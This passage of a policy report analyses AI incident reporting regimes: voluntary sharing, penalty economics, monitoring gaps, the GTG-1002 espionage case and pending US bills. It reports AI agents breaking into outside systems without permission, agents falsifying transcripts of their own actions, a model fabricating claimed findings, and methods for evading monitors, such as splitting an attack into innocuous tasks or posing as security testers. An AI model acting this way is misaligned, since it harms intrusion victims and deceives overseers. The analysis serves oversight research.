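The main voluntary scheme is an agreement among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (March 2025) limits sharing to information about threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and model flaws such as jailbreaks. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their tests.

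The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies. The Forum says these exchanges made its members' models safer, but outsiders have little evidence to check that claim against. In May, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

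The scheme does not seem to have spread the warnings of 2026. OpenAI knew by late May that its agents had reached the internet without permission, but Anthropic searched its own test logs only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. Either OpenAI did not share the earlier warning through the Forum, or the warning did not prompt Anthropic to search.

Companies also publish their own reports. In a late-2025 review of company practices, the Future of Life Institute listed eight OpenAI reports on malicious use since February 2024 and two from Anthropic in 2025. It found none from Meta about frontier models, and no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. It found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of these four companies or at Google DeepMind. Company reports are useful, but each company chooses which cases to include and can include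 only misuse it has noticed.

A broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is still a proposal. An alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, published the plans in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to anyone affected, and a governing body that no single company controls. SAFE would focus on learning from incidents rather than assigning blame. But the alliance had launched a week earlier without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*, 2026), so SAFE may lack the companies whose incidents matter most.

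The US government has a voluntary scheme too. In October three federal agencies published recommended practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents, with channels for reporting them. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. That definition is broader than those in the compulsory US laws, and it would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover.

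#### Different information for different recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed design for voluntary reporting. It proposes that developers give each recipient only the information it needs.

| Information | Government | Other developers that take part | Independent experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the developer trains and deploys its models | Yes | No | No |
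| Risks and harms, including incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and how well they work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An incident report to a competitor would describe the dangerous use but not the model's architecture or training data. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. The scheme could also withhold the developer's name from competitors and experts, but not from trusted government bodies. Developers might pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

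Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also reveal how to make it more capable. They also warn that readers may be able to infer who wrote an anonymous report, which seems likely when there are so few frontier developers. They say their design would suit either a voluntary scheme or a law.

### The arguments for compulsion

When a company discloses an incident, it bears the cost and others get much of the benefit. Suppose that six developers each have one serious incident a year. Disclosing it costs a developer $50 million in lost business and legal expenses, but saves each of the other five $20 million, because they can fix the same weakness in time. If all six disclose, each loses $50 million and saves $100 million, for a net gain of $50 million. But a developer that keeps quiet while the others disclose gains the full $100 million.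 Each therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever the others do, but if all six keep quiet, each is $50 million worse off than if all had disclosed.

Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive reports changes this calculation. A developer that stays silent gains nothing, so joining is worthwhile once at least three others take part. But a developer could satisfy the rule by reporting its minor incidents while keeping the worst one secret. The public also gains from disclosure, and an exchange between companies gives them no reason to consider that benefit.

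A law also removes a company's fear of embarrassing itself by reporting incidents while its competitors stay silent. This may be partly why the largest developers now ask for one. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory national rules that included incident reporting, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the largest developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

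Compulsory reports should be easier to compare. Dixon and Frase say it is hard to combine data from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, because the two use different definitions and classifications. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) identifies the lack of incentives to disclose as another obstacle. If one company reports ten incidents and another reports two, a reader of a voluntary database cannot tell whether the first company is less safe or more honest. But a duty to report does not by itself make data comparable. More than half of US states require hospitals to report serious events based on the same national list, but many states have changed the list, and researchers struggle to combine the results.

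Confidentiality is less clearly a reason to make reporting compulsory. Robusto, in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, argues that only legislation can firmly guarantee reporters secrecy, and that databases without such guarantees mostly collect incidents already in the news. But he wants Congress to create a voluntary federal hub, where reporters could reveal their names only to its staff. His argument supports having a statute, whether or not it makes reporting compulsory.

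### How large would a penalty have to be?

Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million, and that someone discovers a concealed incident 30% of the time. The penalty for concealment is $1 million, the maximum in California and for a first violation in New York and Illinois. The expected penalty is

0.3 × $1 million = $0.3 million

A company that cared only about money would conceal the incident and expect to save $49.7 million. It would do so even if it were certain to be found out, because it would pay only $1 million to avoid a $50 million cost.

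If *C* is the cost of disclosure and *q* is the chance of discovery, a penalty *F* makes disclosure the cheaper choice only when

*F* > *C* / *q*

Here the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million. The EU's maximum penalty of 3% of worldwide turnover would be large enough for any company with a turnover above about $5.6 billion, if regulators actually imposed it.

The calculation leaves out the harm a company suffers when others learn that it hid something. If that harm costs a further *R*, the condition becomes

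*F* > *C* / *q* − *R*

If exposure would cost the company $100 million in lost customers and contracts, the penalty only has to exceed about $67 million. If exposure would cost more than $167 million, the company should disclose even without a penalty. For Cruise, *R* included the loss of its permits. A legal duty may raise *R*, because customers and investors tend to treat breaking the law as worse than keeping quiet.

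Hiding several incidents is also riskier than hiding one. If a company hides five incidents, each with an independent 30% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Investigators would then probably look for the others. A company that deals with the same agency for years also has reason to protect its credibility, so that the agency will believe its account of the next incident.

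Whistleblowers raise *q*, because hundreds of people may know about a serious incident at a large developer, and a manager who proposes to hide it has to trust all of them. Many managers would also obey the law without making any calculation. The example therefore overstates how often companies would conceal incidents, but it shows that the American fines give companies almost no additional reason to be honest.

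### Objections and replies

#### Less candour

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company that must report may therefore let its lawyers write something accurate but uninformative. The Frontier Model Forum fears that companies will share less information with each other if sharing it could oblige them to tell the government.

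Voluntary disclosure also carries legal risks, often with less protection. A plaintiff who learns of a voluntary report can ask a court for it. A statute can reduce the problem by requiring only basic facts in the first notice, such as the time, the systems affected and the steps taken. It can also make the duty to report depend on the incident itself, so that a company takes on no extra duty by telling the Forum about a break-in it must report anyway. Companies would probably still be somewhat less candid. Aviation keeps a separate confidential system for mistakes that only the crew might know about.

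#### Too many trivial reports

Large penalties make over-reporting worse. A lawyer who weighs a possible fine of $167 million against the effort of filling in one more form will advise the company to report everything. The state could reserve its heaviest penalties for companies that knowingly conceal an event on a specific list, and treat honest mistakes about borderline cases leniently. It could also accept monthly totals for common, minor events.

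The Forum does not reject reporting duties, but it wants specific definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm. The disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold.

#### A reason not to look

If a company must report only the incidents it knows about, it can avoid the duty by not looking for them. Kolt and colleagues warn that legally requiring developers to disclose safety test results may deter some from testing rigorously. Raising the penalty for concealment does not help, because it does not apply to a company that never looked for incidents.

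This objection is correct about a law that only requires reporting. The usual answer is to require companies to look for incidents too. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents involving their models, and must give users and other companies a clear way to report them. Anthropic's draft bill would also have registered outside evaluators regularly review each developer and tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. An evaluator has less reason than the developer to avoid finding problems, unless it depends on the developer for future work.

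#### Cost

Filling in a report costs little, but monitoring AI systems and keeping records can be expensive, and a small company has less revenue to pay for them. Robusto suggests forms that require very little information but leave room for much more.

Legislators can also exempt smaller companies, but which companies are exempt depends on how size is measured. The state laws use a revenue test, which spares a well-funded laboratory with no sales from fines. Anthropic's policy framework, which its bill builds on, would cover such a laboratory if it spent enough on AI research. According to Baker Botts, the framework applies to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

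#### Conflicting state rules

A developer that operates nationally may have to report one incident to several states under different deadlines. These requirements currently duplicate each other more than they conflict. California, New York and Illinois define incidents almost identically, and a developer that reports to all three within 72 hours meets each state's ordinary deadline. The burden would grow if many more states wrote their own definitions.

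Congress could set one national rule, which could strengthen or weaken reporting depending on its details. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's approach would let states cover more incidents, so companies might still face several rules. A federal law that overrode every state rule would be simpler, but if Congress set a high threshold for reporting, states could not lower it. As of late November 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law.

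#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. They are stricter when a law makes a business give an opinion on a disputed subject.

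In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that parts of two of the state's laws probably violated the First Amendment. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The businesses in *NetChoice* would have given their assessments only to the state, so a reporting law can be challenged even if it promises to keep reports confidential.

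An incident notice is easier to defend in court if it covers facts, such as when an agent entered another company's servers. Ortega's national security case is more open to legal challenge because the developer has to argue in writing that its system poses no unacceptable threat. A government could reply that preventing mass casualties is a compelling reason to require the argument, but it would also have to show that it required no more than necessary. The safest law would keep the factual notice separate from the national security case, so that the duty to report would survive if a court struck down the rest.

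#### False reassurance

A year without reports may mean that nothing happened, or that nobody noticed or reported what did. Hospitals, for example, have missed much of the harm to their own patients. Officials and the public may still assume that nothing happened. Reports also reduce risk only if somebody learns from them and acts, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds that current incident reporting has structural limits as a way to reduce risk.

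This danger is probably greater with voluntary reports, because companies can leave out whatever they like. Governments can guard against it by comparing sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends supporting independent databases to check what industry reports. Suppose an agency receives 40 reports in a year, an independent database lists 30 incidents of the same kind, and 12 appear in both. The agency has received reports of 40% of the incidents in the database. If it has received reports of the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in total. The true number would probably be higher, because a company has little reason to hide an incident that is already public.

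### Designs between compulsory and voluntary

#### A duty for serious incidents and a voluntary channel for the rest

Dixon and Frase recommend combining three kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report incidents defined by law and could voluntarily report others. The public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own channel. The voluntary and public channels could pick up kinds of incident that lawmakers had not foreseen. Dixon and Frase also think a voluntary option might reduce resistance to the compulsory part.

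The Frontier Model Forum favours a similar division, in which reporting near misses would be mostly voluntary. That would keep the number of compulsory reports low, but companies could choose not to share some of the most valuable information. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that SAFE would gain most from near misses, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

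Simply requiring companies to report all near misses would not solve this. Suppose that reporting a near miss costs a company $2 million, but that a hidden one is discovered only 2% of the time because it has no victim. By the same formula, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million for an event that hurt nobody, and few courts would impose that. For most near misses, a government will get more reports by making them cheap and safe to file than by threatening large fines.

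Some near misses are easier to discover than others. For example, an agent that reaches an outside system may leave traces on another organisation's computers even if it does no damage. Such events belong on the compulsory list because outsiders can sometimes check whether the company reported them, and because the company can recognise them without judging how dangerous they were.

#### Safe harbours for early reports

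A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, as some environmental and financial rules do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes liability protection, or credit with the regulator for good faith, for companies that disclose near misses.

A law that protects companies that report incidents has to specify what the protection covers. If it only bars officials and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, a victim can still sue over the incident and prove the case from other records. If it excuses the underlying conduct, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting the incident. The narrower protection is better for severe incidents, but a government can offer more protection for near misses, where nobody needs compensation.

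A company should lose the protection if it reports only after a journalist or victim has uncovered the incident, or if it leaves out facts it knew. The protection could be strongest for reports within 24 hours, when the agency can still help to contain an attack. In one of Anthropic's accidents, a model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline ran from the event, Anthropic would have missed it however quickly it reported after detecting the incident. A deadline that ran from discovery would reward prompt reports but also help companies that monitor their systems badly, so a legislator who chose it could make adequate monitoring a condition of the protection.

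#### Whistleblower protection

Employees can reveal an incident when their company decides not to. Robusto wants a federal reporting hub to come with protection against retaliation by current and former employers, partly because of concerns that leading AI companies stop staff from speaking about safety. Anthropic's draft bill also includes whistleblower protection. According to Tam, in *United States*, Connecticut's law is narrower than those of the other states and centers on whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks.

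California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. This protection shares some of the reporting duty's weaknesses. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to tell the state in early July 2026 that agents had taken over an internal software service would have needed reason to believe the public faced danger on that scale. A better rule would protect anyone who reports in good faith an event that the agency accepts through its voluntary channel.

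Whistleblowers cannot replace company reports. An employee may know only part of what happened, and may have no right to hand over the records an investigator needs. The main benefit of whistleblowing is that managers disclose incidents themselves because they expect that somebody else will.

#### What the designs achieve together

In the invented example, if a safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure from $50 million to $20 million and whistleblower protection doubled the chance of discovery to 60%, the minimum penalty would fall considerably.

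| Design | Cost of disclosure | Chance of discovery | Penalty must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty alone | $50 million | 30% | $167 million |
| Duty and safe harbour | $20 million | 30% | $67 million |
| Duty and whistleblower protection | $50 million | 60% | $83 million |
| All three | $20 million | 60% | $33 million |

Even the lowest figure is 11 times the $3 million maximum for repeated violations in New York and Illinois. But a legislature could plausibly set a penalty that large for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

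The three designs answer different objections.

| Objection | Duty for serious incidents, voluntary channel for others | Safe harbour | Whistleblower protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less candour | Partly, because most near misses carry no penalty | Largely, for legal risk but not for reputation | No, and staff may put less in writing |
| Trivial reports | Yes, if the list is specific | No, and it may attract more | No |
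| A reason not to look | No | Only if monitoring is a condition | Partly, because staff can reveal that nobody is looking |
| Cost | Partly, because fewer reports are compulsory | Partly, by reducing legal costs | No |
| Conflicting state rules | No | No | No |
| Compelled speech | Partly, because the law compels less | No | No |
| False reassurance | Partly, because public reports provide a check | Partly, if companies report more | Partly, because staff can reveal missing reports |

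Only Congress can settle the conflict between state rules. Companies' incentive not to look for incidents needs a separate remedy, because a safe harbour or a large fine works only if the company knows it has something to report.

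## How would an incident come to light, and what would go unseen?

A law that requires a developer to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it sets no deadline for the discovery. Misuse of a commercial model would usually come to light when the developer's monitoring flagged an account or a victim noticed an intrusion. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on private computers, the developer sees nothing, and the victim probably can't tell that a model was involved.

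### Who might notice

Several groups could notice an incident, and each sees a different part of it.

| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Accounts, requests and the commands a model ran | Events on the victim's computers, or use of other companies' models |
| Victim | The intrusion and the damage | Whether the attacker used AI, and whose |
| Security firm | Malware and methods that recur among its clients | The attacker's exchanges with a model |
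| Outside researcher | Weaknesses that show up in a laboratory | Whether anyone is exploiting them |
| Government evaluator | How a model behaves in tests | What customers do with it |
| Employee | Internal decisions, such as ignoring an alert | Often, the full technical record |
| Member of the public | Harm to themselves or people they know | The cause |

Developers have the widest view of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned other accounts in the same period, but analysed only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found the 832 accounts, but nobody knows how many malicious accounts they missed.

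Sometimes the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

Security firms can also recognise an attacker's methods independently. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on a technique for stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a suspected Russian espionage group that had used the technique while running much of its operation through Claude. Anthropic found that the group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it.

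New York's RAISE Act requires the state to give both developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But whoever files a report has to explain why the incident qualifies, and few people outside a developer could show that a model had deceived its makers or materially contributed to a disaster.

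### GTG-1002: what one developer saw

The best-documented misuse of a deployed model is the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company found the campaign and responded.

Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had built software that split each attack into small jobs for Claude, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

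Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. It credits the "sustained nature of the attack" with triggering detection, so a monitor that judged each request separately might well have missed it. In December Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath that the group had invested significant resources in getting around the company's safeguards and detection before Anthropic caught it (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic's report doesn't give the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't work out how long the group went unnoticed.

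The company then spent ten days working out how large the operation was. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it detected the operation.

Under Ortega's rule, the first notice would have been due before most of that investigation had taken place. Anthropic might have been able to report little more than a group of suspicious accounts and a few apparent targets, but that could have been enough for an agency to warn those targets.

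#### What the logs could not settle

Claude overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. A model's claim in a log that it stole a database is therefore weak evidence that it did. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. To confirm one, somebody generally has to check the victim's systems.

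The developer may also see only the first part of an attack. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after the initial intrusions. If those teams used other tools, their work would not appear in Anthropic's records.

#### What outside experts questioned

Security researchers wanted more detail than Anthropic published about an intrusion campaign. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that such reports normally include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attacker's tools and the addresses of the computers it used. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces. Anthropic's report included none, so readers could not use it to check whether the same group had attacked them.

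CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* includes several other objections. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it remained unclear which tasks AI had truly accelerated and how often humans had to step in.

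Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. He also conceded that "most autonomous" was a relative term. Humans had done what he called the hardest part, building the software that ran the attacks, and they reviewed Claude's work before it moved to the next stage.

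Klein's reply answers only part of the criticism. An organisation that had no agreement with Anthropic, and that Anthropic had not identified as a target, received nothing to search for. Readers also had no logs to check the company's figures against. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic first put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. A confidential report to an agency could have included the prompts and indicators that Anthropic didn't want to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report does have a section for indicators of compromise in the Russian case.

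### What monitoring needs

Investigators can reconstruct an incident only if the records still exist. Anthropic's break-ins during testing went unnoticed for up to about three months. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have none left from an incident discovered that late.

The records must also be trustworthy. Some of the agents in the July break-in falsified transcripts of their own actions. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a summary of a memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argues that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. It also says that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. A developer can at least keep its logs on systems that its agents cannot reach.

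It also has to connect accounts that belong to the same attacker, and the name on an account may not help. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use Claude, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities would have led investigators to another victim, so they had to look for patterns in how people used the account.

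The victim has the opposite problem, since it may see an agent's actions without knowing whose agent it is. GovAI recommends making attribution more reliable, and a law could do this by requiring developers to attach a verifiable identifier to every request their agents send to an outside system. This would help with an agent that went astray by accident, but a human attacker would route the traffic through another computer and remove the identifier.

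### What monitoring costs in privacy

Even an accurate monitor flags many innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

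If employees read the flagged conversations, they will see many medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets. A second automated check with the same accuracy could reduce the total to 81 attackers and about ten innocent customers, but only if the two checks made independent mistakes. They probably wouldn't, because a legitimate security tester's requests look much like an attacker's, as the GTG-1002 operators understood.

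Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A hospital or law firm may need such terms to meet its duties of confidentiality. The developer can still screen each request as it arrives, but it can't look back for a pattern that nobody recognised at the time. If criminals stole such a customer's API key, the developer would have little to investigate.

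A developer that deletes some customers' conversations could still keep records of their timing and volume, which reveal a good deal without showing what anyone wrote. According to CyberScoop, the GTG-1002 group worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off, which helped Anthropic link it to China. Anthropic also compared the amount of data going into Claude with the amount of text coming out, and took the difference as further evidence that the model was analysing stolen information. Such records would be much less useful against biological weapons, where a few questions at an ordinary pace could matter more than thousands of rapid requests.

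### What developers cannot see

#### Open-weight models on private computers

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer has no account to ban and no log to search, so it could miss even a serious attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper from a University of Toronto team, reports that a freely available model could drive a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and adapt its attack to each target. The worm didn't use any company's AI service, so no provider could have monitored its use of the model or cut off its access.

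The experiment used a closed network of simulated devices. The worm exploited only known weaknesses, and building it still required technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. The study shows that an attacker could build such a worm without a frontier model or a commercial account, so a reporting law that depended on either would miss the attack. It does not show that criminals are already using such worms.

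States may also prefer models that nobody else can monitor. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that if she were a Chinese state hacker, she would probably build something in-house. She also suspected that the GTG-1002 group wanted Anthropic to notice it, though that is speculation. If she is right that a secretive state would build its own tools, the campaigns that American developers catch are a poor sample of those that states run.

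#### Foreign and smaller developers

Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists Chinese rules that require generative AI providers to act promptly on illegal content or misuse and inform the Chinese authorities. If someone used a Chinese company's model to attack an American power grid, the United States might have to rely on the Chinese government to pass the report on. An American law could apply to foreign companies that sell to Americans, but it would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

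The state laws also leave out developers whose models fall below the computing threshold. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for AI agents, because the danger depends partly on what an agent can reach. By early 2026, they write, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded tools could operate in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, tool use and deployment setting.

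Those criteria match the danger better but are harder to apply. A company can count the operations it used to train a model, but it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a water utility's controls.

#### Attacks divided among several providers

An attacker can use one company's model to study a target, another's to write code and a third's to sort through stolen files. Suppose an attack takes 60 steps and a monitor must see 20 of them to recognise it. A company that handled all 60 would detect the attack a third of the way through. If the attacker spreads the steps evenly over four companies, each sees only 15 and none of them recognises the attack.

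Anthropic says it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude. Companies could combine their evidence, but a company that hasn't recognised the part of an attack it can see doesn't know it has anything to share. An agency that received lower-level alerts from all of them might connect the parts, but it would also collect information about many more innocent customers.

### What public databases add

Databases built from news reports and public submissions can include incidents from any developer, including small or foreign ones. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a project that uses language models to classify 1,600 reports from the AI Incident Database. The project's *NatSec Incident View* rates each incident on five kinds of national security impact, and on how novel, imminent and autonomous the threat was.

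The number of incidents with a high national security rating rose from 10 in 2023 to 29 in 2024, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *NatSec Impact*. Most involved systems under human control. Officials can use such figures to see what kinds of misuse are reaching the public. The increase doesn't show that the danger nearly tripled, because journalists may simply have paid more attention to AI. The comparison also ends before the break-ins of 2026.

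The ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion. One reason for disagreement was incomplete incident reports, which better software can't fix. The project also warns in its *Incident Timeline* that voluntary submissions inevitably bias the sample.

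Much of the information about misuse in public databases also comes from developers. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), summarises Anthropic's analysis of the 832 banned accounts. This one AI-generated summary covers hundreds of separate cases, and the monitor would have had no analysis to summarise if Anthropic had not published one. Attacks that a developer stops without disclosing them will rarely appear in any such database.

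Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years, companies and governments have not contributed their own incidents as he had hoped. He thinks that companies are best placed to understand why their systems fail, but that fear of lawsuits keeps them from writing it down. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, since they already have well-established ways of collecting information about software flaws. That would suit a national security regime, but it would leave out accidents that nobody regards as a security matter.

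### Ways to narrow the gaps

#### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Matias and Zhang recommend that incident reporting cover the whole supply chain through which a model reaches its users. For an open-weight model, the most useful companies to add would be those that run it for paying customers. These hosts can see requests much as a developer can, so a law could give them similar duties to monitor and report.

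A cloud company that only rents out computers knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it may not know which model they are running. In 2023 two GovAI researchers, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that the US government make computing providers verify their customers' identities. This would help investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, unless the attacker used a stolen account.

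Neither duty would apply to a model running on an attacker's own hardware. The Toronto worm could also install its model on suitable machines it took over, so an investigator who traced the computing power might find only another victim. Duties on hosts would make secret misuse less convenient, and would probably catch careless criminals more often than they would catch intelligence services.

#### Reporting channels for victims

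Victims can report attacks involving any model, including models that no developer can monitor. A reporting form should therefore not require victims to prove that the attacker used AI. It could include fields for the time of the attack, the network addresses involved and any unusual signs, such as several operations per second.

The receiving agency could then ask developers and hosts to search their logs for the same addresses and times. If one of them found a match, the victim would learn more about the attacker, and the developer would learn about an incident that its own monitoring had missed. Such searches should be narrow, covering for example one address during one hour, because a request for every conversation about power grids would expose thousands of engineers and students.

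Even if no company found a match, the attacker might still have used AI. The model might have been private, or a customer's contract might have prevented the developer from keeping the records.

#### Log-preservation rules

China already requires deepfake services to preserve records when they remove harmful content, according to the Future of Life Institute. GovAI recommends a data-preservation rule for AI developers. The simplest version would require them to keep everything for a year, but thieves could steal the stored conversations and litigants could demand them.

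A less intrusive law could require developers to keep timing and volume data for a long period and ordinary conversations for a short one. When a monitor raised a serious alert or an agency passed on a victim's report, the developer would have to stop deleting the related records. This would preserve evidence about known suspects, but earlier conversations might already have been deleted.

Customers with no-retention contracts could keep encrypted logs themselves and release the relevant part after an incident. The developer would still hold none of their conversations. However, a customer that was the attacker could destroy or withhold the logs, so the law might limit this option to organisations whose identity the developer had checked.

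## Who should receive the reports, and what should they be able to do?

In the United States, the best recipient would be a single federal office that reads reports around the clock and passes on warnings within hours, with a separate body to investigate. No such office exists, and current reporting laws send reports to state officials, although defending the country against foreign hackers and biological weapons is mostly a federal task. Several bills would send the reports to the federal government instead, but they differ on which department would receive them, and none had become law by early December 2026.

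### State offices with a federal task

California's Office of Emergency Services is the only state recipient whose law is already in force. It has long experience responding to emergencies at any hour, and it runs the state's cybersecurity centre, which works with federal agencies. New York's new office, DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator. Illinois's emergency management agency may be the best suited to the task because it has a homeland security office.

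Little is public about who will read the reports. Ziosi and colleagues note that one of their co-authors, Michael Chen, now works at the California office. Two other contributors joined developers, Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. The states must compete with developers for people who can analyse AI incidents.

SB 53 gives the California office no power to demand records or order a fix, and lets it decide whether to forward reports to federal agencies. Suppose a developer reports an incident involving an account that only a US intelligence agency could connect to a hostile state. California has no reason to think the report is unusual, so it may not forward it, and the agency cannot ask for a report it does not know exists. The states could largely solve this without Congress by agreeing to send every report to a named federal office on the day it arrives.

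### What the federal bills would do

Congress began by considering voluntary reporting. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, would have created a public database of AI incidents and an AI security centre inside the National Security Agency. It expired with that Congress. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a newer, similar bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would run a voluntary programme and database for AI flaws.

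Three bills from the summer of 2026 would make reporting mandatory. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions of their Great American AI Act draft into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with Moran.

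| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | 72 hours, and 24 hours to the police if life is in danger | 15 days |
| Coverage | Models that Commerce designates as potentially dangerous | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million the year before |
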